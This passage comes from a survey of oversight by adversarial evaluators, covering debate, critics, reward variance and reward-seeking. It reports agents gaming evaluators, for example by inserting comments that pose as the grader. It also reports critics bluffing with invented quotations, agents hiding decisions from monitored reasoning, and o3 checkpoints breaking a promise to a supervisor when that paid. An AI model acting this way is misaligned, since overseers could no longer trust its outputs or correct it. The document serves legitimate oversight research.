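With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the stock is on the order of 100,000 examples for an evaluator with a thousand parameters and 100 billion for one with a billion parameters. An agent is unlikely to recite 100 billion examples, so the theorem doesn't explain why agents with large evaluators fall into repetitive habits. It does clarify what parity means. When an evaluator can do no better than guess, this shows only that evaluators of its size can't distinguish the two distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly notes that a small measured distance can mean either a close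 match or an evaluator too weak to detect the difference.

Later work looked for conditions under which parity is better evidence that the agent's output matches the data. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) reports that Bai and colleagues found cases in which the distance measured by the evaluator tracks the true distance, provided that some setting of the agent can reproduce the data exactly. The obvious hope is that an evaluator much larger than its agent would always be good enough.

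Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, showed that this hope probably fails. They assume, as cryptographers widely believe, that a certain kind of pseudorandom generator exists. This is a simple function that stretches a short random input into a longer output that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. They used such a function to build a small generating network whose outputs are far from the target distribution, although no evaluator of practical size can tell the two apart. Practical size here means any size that grows as a fixed power of the generator's input length, so the evaluator may be vastly larger than the agent. Evaluators they trained in the ordinary way also failed to detect one such construction.

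This rules out a general guarantee that enough extra size will keep an evaluator ahead of the agent. But Chen and colleagues built their strategy by hand, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would ever lead an agent to one like it. The result also leaves room for only a narrow kind of harm. If no practical evaluator can tell two sets of outputs apart, any fault that such an evaluator could recognise must be equally common in both. The remaining harm could be something like a message hidden in the choice of words, which only a reader with the key can see.

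### When the evaluator is too far ahead

The opposite risk is that an evaluator too far ahead of the agent gives it nothing to learn from. Researchers first encountered this with image generators, which learn from the evaluator's gradient, a measure of how small changes to an image would affect its score. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proved that if the generated and real images hardly overlap, an ideal evaluator separates them perfectly and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It scores every generated image 0, even after a small improvement. In an experiment with a fixed generator, the gradient shrank by up to a factor of 100,000 over 4,000 evaluator updates. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) describes the resulting dilemma, in which the generator gets inaccurate feedback from a poor evaluator but almost stops learning with an excellent one.

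A language model learns from the evaluator's scores rather than its gradient, but it can run into the same problem. If an evaluator compares each of the agent's abstracts with a real one and always picks the real one, every abstract earns zero. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this precise in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* with the *reward variance*, which measures how far apart the evaluator's scores are on answers the agent is likely to give. If $V$ is the average variance at the start of training, the time the agent needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

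The result holds however accurate the evaluator is, because accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher. An evaluator could rank every answer correctly and still give all of the agent's likely answers scores between 0.500 and 0.501. Razin and colleagues used a high-quality reward model as the true reward and made a copy that ranked every pair of answers in the same order but with smaller score differences. The 2.8-billion-parameter agent improved much more slowly with this copy than with evaluators that ranked only about two thirds of its answer pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, some of the flawed evaluators did better than the true reward. They lost this advantage with longer training, and the true quality levelled off or fell as the agent began to exploit their errors.

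Razin and colleagues mostly used an update rule that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores, so the slowdown may be milder under GRPO.

They also proved that no evaluator is best for every agent. Suppose A and B are both excellent answers, but one evaluator rewards only A and another rewards only B. An agent that sometimes writes A and almost never writes B learns quickly from the first evaluator and hardly at all from the second. An agent with the opposite habits learns quickly only from the second. How much an evaluator's lead helps therefore depends on what the agent can already do, so ranking evaluators on a fixed test can't show how useful that lead will be.

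An evaluator can also be too large for the data it learns from. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) shows that the set of possible evaluators must be rich enough to distinguish different distributions, but small enough that what an evaluator learns from limited examples also holds for new ones. An evaluator with too much freedom and too few references can memorise the references and reject everything else, including excellent work.

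### Keeping the lead in a usable range

Bou and colleagues used three techniques to keep the evaluator's lead from growing or changing too fast. The first is an initial warm-up period, when the evaluator updates without restriction, because an evaluator that cannot yet tell the two sources apart would reward the agent more or less at random. GAD goes further and trains its evaluator before adversarial training begins.

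The second is their rule for pausing the evaluator's updates, which takes effect after the warm-up. At each step $t$, the program measures the evaluator's accuracy $a_t$ at telling the agent's current outputs from the references, and keeps a running average. In the grant experiment this was

$$\bar{a}_t = 0.95\,\bar{a}_{t-1} + 0.05\,a_t.$$

If the average rises above 75%, the evaluator skips its update. For example, if the average is 70% and the evaluator starts scoring 90% on every batch, updates stop after six steps. After 50 skipped updates in a row, the evaluator updates anyway to keep up with changes in the agent's behavior. The threshold for multiplication was 90%.

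The third technique, which they used only for the grant abstracts, is to change the scores slowly. The program keeps two copies of the evaluator. One learns from every batch that the pausing rule lets through, and the other gives the agent its rewards. With $\phi$ for the weights of the learning copy and $\bar\phi$ for those of the scoring copy, each update sets

$$\bar\phi \leftarrow 0.995\,\bar\phi + 0.005\,\phi.$$

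After about 138 updates, half of the scoring copy's old weights have been replaced. This gradual replacement keeps the agent from adapting to every brief change in the evaluator's scores. It also makes training less safe, because when the learning copy learns to detect a trick, the scoring copy keeps rewarding it for a while. Bou and colleagues kept most of these settings fixed, so their results don't show how much each technique contributed, and the grant run still swung back and forth with all three techniques in use.

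The fourth premise holds up reasonably well in these experiments, since agents did learn from evaluators that were ahead of them. If the lead is measured by size, it need not be small. On Countdown-Code, the agent learned something from all the evaluators, which ranged from its own size to 19 times larger, and Kirchner and colleagues' method worked with evaluators far smaller than the agent. If the lead is measured by how easily the evaluator recognises the agent's current work, there does seem to be a range to stay within. When an ideal evaluator is 75% accurate, the two distributions it is telling apart still overlap by half, but at 90% they overlap by only a fifth. Bricman's evidence is that generative adversarial networks work at all, but this is weaker support than it seems because their developers often have to adjust the balance by hand.

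Developers can't use the pausing rule to determine whether the evaluator is ahead in the sense that matters most to an oversight league, because the evaluator's accuracy falls in the same way whether the agent writes better abstracts or finds a blind spot. To distinguish the two, developers could keep a second, stronger evaluator that never supplies the reward. They could make it as far ahead of the agent as possible, since the agent would not have to learn from its scores.

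## How a weaker evaluator can be helped to judge a stronger agent

For the most capable agents, developers may not have a second, stronger evaluator and would have to rely on people and older models, all weaker than the agent. Bricman's third premise is that people in this position fall behind, because they can't improve at judging as fast as the agent improves at fooling them. Bricman makes an exception for technology that augments human abilities, such as the AI assistants Christiano would give his demonstrators. Researchers have since tested several other aids that might qualify, mostly on models but also on people.

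### An opponent who points out errors

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving the agent an opponent of equal ability in a zero-sum debate. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know much less than either, decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose the agent defends a grant abstract that promises a trial of 4,000 patients within two years. The opponent points out that the only hospital in the abstract treats 300 such patients a year. A judge with no medical training can work out that the trial would take more than thirteen years, so the agent has to answer the point or lose. Finding the problem is usually the hard part, and the opponent did that for the judge.

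The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If so, each side does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether the claim holds in a given setting, but they show how powerful debate could be if it does. Suppose the agent says that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and the judge has time to test only one number. The agent must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the opponent identifies that half. The agent then splits it in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it.

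In complexity theory, a judge limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the question's length) can check proposed solutions to problems in NP. By watching a debate between perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy for debates between real models in front of people.

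The prime-counting debate works because the opponent can always tell which half is wrong. In a long argument about a research plan, the opponent might be sure the conclusion is false but unable to find the faulty step. Later theoretical work by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues tries to deal with such arguments. Debate also needs evidence the judge can trust. If an abstract reports an invented result in mice, the opponent can call it an invention, but the judge can't tell who is right unless someone produces the data.

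Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw only six pixels of an image identified 59.4% of the digits. When two debaters who could see the whole image chose the pixels, it identified 88.9%.

### Training against an evaluator that hears both sides

To be useful, a form of debate also has to keep working when an agent is trained with it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) The agent was a language model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the evaluator was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller frozen model that had no answer key.

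In the ordinary version, the evaluator read the agent's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The share of "yes" votes was the agent's reward, $r$. In the debate version, a critic first wrote a short argument against the solution, and the evaluator read both before voting. The critic's reward was $1 - r$. The same model played both roles with different prompts. Each role's private reasoning was hidden from the other role and from the evaluator.

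Kenton and colleagues tracked the evaluator's judgement with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Suppose the agent solves 70 of 100 problems, and the evaluator accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If the evaluator later accepts 69 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, the agent's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96, but the coefficient drops to 0.20.

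Without a critic, the reward rose during training while the coefficient fell steadily, and the agent's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% with a verifiable reward. The two-point gain is modest, and it probably matters more that accuracy didn't collapse, because developers with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

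The evaluator without a critic came to accept some crude tricks. The agent learned to insert comments into its solutions in which it posed as the evaluator or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The agent also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the evaluator's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

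Debate took longer to reach its peak. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the agent to solve problems. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and soon won almost every debate, because the evaluator favoured longer arguments. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, without restraints like this, debate training will by default produce debaters that game the evaluator.

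The critic also had to keep learning. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one. This fits the earlier evidence for co-training, although here the critic learned while the evaluator stayed fixed. Showing the evaluator two of the agent's own solutions and asking it to pick the better one led the agent to game the evaluator faster. Comparing pairs did help in RARO, probably because one answer in each pair came from an expert.

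The capability gap in these experiments was small. The evaluator could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself, while the agent started slightly below that and finished eight percentage points above it. To test a weaker evaluator, Kenton and colleagues turned off its reasoning and limited its verdicts to fifty words. The agent then gamed it faster, and a critic helped less. Letting the agent reply to the critic restored accuracy to nearly the level the ordinary evaluator had reached with a critic.

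But the debates fell short of what Irving and colleagues had hoped for. Against the weakened evaluator, the critic invented quotations from the agent's solutions and wrote its accusations in capitals, and the agent replied in the same style. The evaluator's verdicts still improved, perhaps because the two sides' bluffs partly cancelled each other out.

### When an evaluator can use a critic

When Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to train a critic, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but made slow progress at convincing the evaluator. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when an evaluator makes good use of a critic, without training any models. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. They compared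 the weaker model's verdicts when only the stronger model had argued for its solution with its verdicts when a second copy of the stronger model had also said whether it agreed and why.

The gains in the table are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well the evaluator identifies right and wrong solutions.

| Stronger model | Evaluator | Solved by stronger model | Solved by evaluator | Gain from the critic |
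|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 122B | Qwen3.5, 35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss, 120B | gpt-oss, 20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 35B | Qwen3, 4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be chance. The gap in solving ability does not explain the pattern, since the third and fourth pairings have almost the same gap but very different gains. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the evaluator at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the evaluator checked its criticisms. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better at this than the evaluator, and the evaluator mostly noted the critic's disagreement instead of checking it. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only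 five pairings, but it gives developers something to measure before training starts.

Most of the benefit came from the evaluators accepting wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single criticism was about as useful as a full exchange. The agent's reply may have mattered more in Kenton and colleagues' weakened setting because their critic had learned to bluff.

#### People as judges

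*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on 507 people, using questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, in which they were not experts. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

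Reading the debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Guessing would give 50%, though, and the percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is small enough that 57.6% is within the margin of error of 50%. There is good evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it made people reliable judges. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

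Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the rise was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

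These results count somewhat against the third premise, because people judged better with this help than without it. But the premise is about whether people can keep up as the agent improves. A critic made from the same model as the agent improves along with it, while a person's ability to check the critic's claims does not. In Engels and colleagues' oversight games, which included debate, the evaluator's side succeeded less often as the agent became stronger. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments also had not been trained to persuade these judges, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning would have been.

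### An outside check on the weakest claim

Developers can avoid relying on the evaluator's judgement of a criticism if something else can check it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, have a critic pick the one claim in the agent's answer that is most likely to be false, and an outside validator then checks that claim. If it is false, the critic earns 1 and the agent 0. If it is true, the agent earns 1 and the critic 0. (RLAC stands for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic.)

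An answer $y$ is fully correct only if it meets every requirement $c$ on some list $C$. Let $R(y, c)$ be 1 if it meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal reward is then

$$\min_{c \in C} R(y, c),$$

which is 0 as soon as one requirement fails. Computing it directly means checking the whole list, and a program may have infinitely many possible inputs to test. A perfect critic would find a failed requirement whenever there was one, so a single check would give the same reward. A real critic misses some failures, which makes the reward too generous. But if the validator is sound, the agent never loses reward over a true claim.

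In one experiment, the agent wrote short biographies and the validator checked claims against Wikipedia. For eight-sentence biographies by a model with 8 billion parameters, RLAC raised the share of correct claims from 0.653 to 0.889. Checking every claim during training raised it to 0.867 but took about 439,000 checks, 5.7 times RLAC's 77,000. Training on a learned reward model, with no checks, raised it to only 0.723. RLAC's advantage in factuality over checking every claim is small, so the saving in checks is the more important result.

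For programming, the critic proposed a test case that it expected the agent's program to fail. The table gives average scores on standard benchmarks for two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Learned reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Existing test cases | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC used 2,000 training problems, about 9% of the number available to the other methods. It again improved only slightly on the best alternative.

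Wu and colleagues also tried a frozen critic on the biographies, with a smaller agent. The share of correct claims was slightly higher than with co-training (0.825 against 0.817), but the agent achieved this by writing less, averaging 17.8 correct claims per biography compared with 21.6 under co-training. Late in training, about 19% of the claims the frozen critic picked were false, compared with about 40% of the co-trained critic's picks. The frozen critic was doing little better than picking at random, since about 17.5% of all the claims in the finished agent's biographies were false. When the validator gave random verdicts, the biographies ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

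RLAC depends on an outside source that has the correct answer. Such a source could confirm whether a hospital agreed to join a trial, but not whether a grant abstract is interesting. The biography experiments also don't show whether a weaker critic could find a stronger agent's errors, because the critic and the agent started as the same model.

### Committing to an answer first

Even without an outside source, an evaluator may still be able to judge better than its verdicts suggest. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

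Zhou then showed the answers to other evaluators that had not been used in the training. The table gives the share of *wrong* answers that each evaluator accepted.

| Evaluator | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B (the agent's own model) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
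| Unanimous vote of three model families | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Larger evaluators did better, but the 14B model still accepted three quarters of the wrong answers. Requiring evaluators from three different model families to agree still missed more than half of them. The Llama model's rate of accepting wrong answers rose least, which fits Wang's finding that answers that fool Qwen evaluators only partly fool an evaluator from another family.

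A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose two evaluators each accept half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept a wrong answer a quarter of the time, but if both accept whatever looks plausible, they accept the same half and the second adds nothing. Training then moves more of the agent's errors into that half. When Zhou trained the agent against the panel's unanimous vote, the share of the agent's wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a 14B evaluator outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

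Zhou makes the evaluator write down its own answer before judging the agent's. The 4B evaluator accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first, with the agent's still in view. An evaluator that commits first and accepts only exact matches can be fooled only when it makes the same mistake as the agent. If it reaches its answer independently, it can't accept wrong answers at a rate higher than its own error rate, which was about 7% here. Wang's evaluators had to say yes or no without reasoning first, and they may have been easy to game partly because they never worked out their own answers.

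In a stricter version, the evaluator solved the problem without seeing the agent's answer. When this version was used as the training reward, the evaluator accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The new reward prevented gaming, but the agent's math accuracy stayed roughly flat over two rounds.

In this experiment the evaluator was stronger than the agent, the reverse of the gap in the third premise. The evaluator could solve 93% of the problems, while the agent solved only about 20% because Zhou had suppressed its reasoning. An evaluator might instead solve 40% of a set of problems and the agent 90%. On the 60% that the evaluator gets wrong, committing to its own answer first makes it reject every right answer, and the agent can earn reward only by reproducing the evaluator's mistake.

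This problem starts to appear in Zhou's programming tests, where evaluators chose the best of 16 programs for each task and accepted their choice more often than it worked. Committing to their own solution first cut this excess from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8B evaluator, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7B evaluator, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Committing first only helps an evaluator use the ability it already has, and it requires answers that a program can match exactly. For open-ended work, Zhou suggests having the evaluator commit to criteria or tests in advance, which nobody has yet tried in this setting.

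### Knowing what the agent knows

An agent often has information about its answer that the answer doesn't contain. If it copies a paragraph from an obscure thesis, it may have the source in memory, while an evaluator that has never read the thesis sees only good prose. Christiano calls this the problem of informed oversight. To solve it, the evaluator must be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is. An evaluator that can't do this may reward actions that the agent has good reason to think are bad.

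Giving the evaluator the same data as the agent isn't always enough. An agent that defends a computer network might recognise from the logs that a certain change would let an attacker in, while a weaker evaluator could read the same logs and miss it.

*Informed oversight*, a short formal account, considers letting the evaluator see the agent's thought processes as well as its action. The evaluator could then, in principle, estimate the action's value as well as the agent can. But it would have to understand something about how the agent works to interpret those thought processes, and the account calls for a more general solution that assumes less.

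A language model's reasoning is easiest to read when the model writes it down. Baker and colleagues detected cheating by having a weaker model monitor a stronger agent's written reasoning. The monitor's success is direct evidence that a weaker evaluator can benefit from seeing an agent's reasoning, provided that the written reasoning reflects how the agent reached its answer and the monitor's verdicts don't affect the agent's reward.

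Internal activations are harder to interpret. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor made good use of a frozen evaluator's activations, but that is weak evidence that an agent's activations would reveal what the agent knows. Bricman considered tools for inspecting a model's internals optional in an oversight league, but suggested that giving them only to the evaluator could help it keep its lead.

Showing the evaluator the agent's reasoning is also hard to combine with learning from human examples, which usually don't include reasoning. An evaluator that reads reasoning would need other labeled training data, such as reasoning from solutions with planted errors.

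Debate offers a partial substitute, because a critic made from the same model shares most of the agent's knowledge and earns reward for revealing evidence against the answer. But the critic lacks access to the agent's private reasoning about that answer, including any decision to invent a result. Developers could give the critic access, but the agent would then earn more reward by keeping such decisions out of that reasoning.

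## Whether the agent learns the task or learns the evaluator

If an agent learns to leave a decision out of its reasoning, training may just have made one way of writing more likely than another, or the agent may have learned that something is scoring it and may be choosing its words accordingly. Developers who see only outputs and scores can't tell which has happened. The difference matters once nobody is scoring the agent, and it also affects Bricman's fifth premise, that an overtaken evaluator can never catch up.

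### Two agents with the same scores

Suppose two agents both write good grant abstracts. One, the task-learner, writes clearly and promises only what the project can deliver. The other, the score-seeker, predicts what its evaluator will like and writes that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the score-seeker's disposition reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader, which can be anything that scores or monitors it, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so its behaviour would change if those beliefs changed. Saying that an agent "aims" at the score is shorthand for this.

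As long as the evaluator gives its highest scores to good abstracts, both agents write good abstracts and earn the same reward. The training algorithm works from outputs and scores, so it doesn't favor the task-learner over the score-seeker. More varied prompts don't help if the score-seeker can predict the evaluator's scores on those too.

The evaluator's errors give the score-seeker an advantage over the task-learner. Suppose the evaluator prefers the good answer on 98% of prompts and a bad one on the rest, and an agent earns 1 for the preferred answer and 0 otherwise. The task-learner averages 0.98, while a score-seeker that always predicts the evaluator correctly averages 1, so training favours the score-seeker. The task-learner averages more only if the score-seeker mispredicts the evaluator on more than 2% of prompts.

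The agents' behaviour would differ most after training. If the evaluator is gone or can no longer affect the agent, the task-learner still has a reason to write an honest abstract, but the score-seeker may not.

Score-seeking and gaming the evaluator can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each combination.

| | Gives no thought to reward | Works out what will earn reward |
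|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended | Solves a programming task | Considers faking a test result, expects a grader to notice, and solves the task properly |
| Games the evaluator | Steers a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game | Considers faking a test result, expects it to pay, and does it |

The boat had no concept of a reward. An agent that seeks a high score but solves its task properly is harder for an evaluator to detect, because nothing is wrong with its output.

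### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay with Garrett Baker that it is a mistake to build an agent whose only aim is a high grade. In their example, a mother could make her child care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would *rate* as working hard. Either child would behave well at first. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans higher if they involve the gym. As the child who cares about her ratings gets better at predicting them, he spends more time near the gym and less on his work, while the child who cares about working hard keeps working.

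The argument has four premises:

1. The agent picks the plan that it expects the grader to rate highest, and nothing else matters to it.
2. The grader overrates some plans, and there are so many possible plans that some bad ones get higher grades than any good one.
3. A more capable agent searches more of these plans and predicts the grader better, so it eventually finds the bad ones.
4. Nobody can build a grader that no plan will fool, because neither people nor learned models are secure against inputs that someone has designed to mislead them.

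If all four hold, a capable enough agent will end up with plans that exploit the grader's mistakes. Turner thinks this would happen whether the goal was to pet dogs, make diamonds or play tic-tac-toe, and concludes that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the complexity of human values.

The experiments with frozen evaluators support the second and third premises, at least for open-ended work. The fourth seems too strong if it covers every task. No arithmetic expression can make a correct Countdown checker accept a wrong answer. But Turner is thinking of agents that plan in the real world, where a plan can include interfering with the grader, and even an exact checker doesn't protect against an agent that can alter it.

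#### Reward need not become the aim

The first premise describes the finished agent, and training with an evaluator doesn't have to produce an agent like that. Turner acknowledges this. The essay criticizes agents that make decisions by aiming at the grade, but Turner doesn't object to using grades during training to make an agent care about the task itself.

This is a strong reply on behalf of oversight leagues. Reward changes the agent's weights by strengthening whatever computations led to a high-scoring output, and those computations need not take the score into account. Even an agent with an aim may not search hard enough for the argument to apply. Turner accepts that someone who chooses among three research projects in a bad mood may choose badly, but expects little harm to result. The danger comes from searching a huge space of plans for the one with the highest grade.

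So we can't determine from Turner's argument whether a given agent will become a score-seeker, but the argument does explain why that would be bad. A score-seeker always has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes, while a task-learner would learn to exploit them only if it found them by chance and training reinforced the result.

#### Co-training repairs the flaws

Another reply is that the evaluator only has to withstand plans the current agent can find, and it can improve before the agent becomes more capable. This is the idea of an oversight league, and Turner considered something very close to it.

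Turner objects that judging a plan is no easier than writing one when the writer knows how the judge works and wants only a high grade. A person of ordinary ability could not safely judge plans written by an equally able person with that motive, and Turner sees no reason for this to improve as both become more intelligent. The design also makes two parts of one system spend effort working against each other.

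Co-training worked better in the experiments than this suggests. In GAD, an evaluator that started as a copy of the agent and was updated alongside it stayed useful long after a frozen one had failed. But the updated evaluator had a steady supply of replies from GPT-5-Chat, and nobody knows whether the agent was a score-seeker.

Repairing a flaw also removes only one opportunity to exploit the evaluator. Afterwards the task-learner and the score-seeker earn the same scores again, so training doesn't favour the task-learner. Co-training might even favour score-seeking, because an agent that works out what the current evaluator rewards can keep earning high scores after the evaluator learns to penalise a particular exploit. The agent would need some evidence about the current evaluator while it works, such as grading instructions in its prompt. This is a conjecture that experiments on co-training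 haven't yet tested.

### Why varied training might favour score-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines more generally why some traits become common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures on a trait. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as score-seeking.

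A toy calculation shows why. Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of the habits that earned reward in that round, and there is enough compute for eight rounds. Each kind of task has its own useful habit. A general habit, working out what the grader rewards, is useful on every task but starts with a hundredth of the weight.

If all eight rounds use one kind of task, the general habit and the habit specific to that task both double in weight eight times, so the general one still has a hundredth of the specific one's weight. If each round uses a different kind of task, each specific habit doubles once and the general habit doubles eight times. The general habit's weight then rises by a factor of 128 relative to each specific habit's, which makes it slightly larger than any of them.

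*Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in a toy model. The rarer score-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before that reasoning dominates. The boundary between the conditions where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line on log-log axes, so making the reasoning ten times rarer multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor but doesn't rule out that it will dominate.

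Both calculations depend on score-seeking earning about as much reward as doing the task directly. If it requires extra reasoning or leads to wrong guesses, it will spread more slowly or not at all. Other aims could spread for the same reasons. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motivations just as seriously, and that they carry different risks. For example, an agent might seek high scores to avoid being modified. It would then have no reason to keep seeking high scores from graders that could no longer modify it.

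### Changing what the agent believes about its grader

Scores can't distinguish an agent that has learned the task from one that has learned the evaluator, so Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They did this by fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the new belief were true. Telling the model in the prompt would not have been reliable, because a capable model may suspect a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

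One belief concerned two ways of writing a loop in Python, the for-loop and the shorter list comprehension. They made two copies of a model. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. The documents for the other copy reverse this. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $f$ is a feature such as comprehensions, and $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model uses it. $G_f$ means that the grader prefers the feature, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the rival authority, such as users or the developer, prefers its opposite. If one copy uses comprehensions in 80% of programs and the other in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

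A model that reads many documents about comprehensions may use more of them simply because it has read about them so often, or because it infers that users would like them too. Both copies read about comprehensions equally often, so comparing the copies should largely cancel out these effects.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the gaps correctly indicated which authority each version had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to game its tests, and its average gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

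#### What happened during o3's training

They then tested several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU law, so training had not just made the model more obedient to whatever authority it had read about.

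The fuller account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), includes a more worrying test. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In the documents, either the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

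| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't cause its dishonesty. They did make it much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developer's leadership supposedly wanted the task done. Because this honesty depends on the model's belief, a good grader could get good behaviour, but the model might act differently if it thought nobody was grading.

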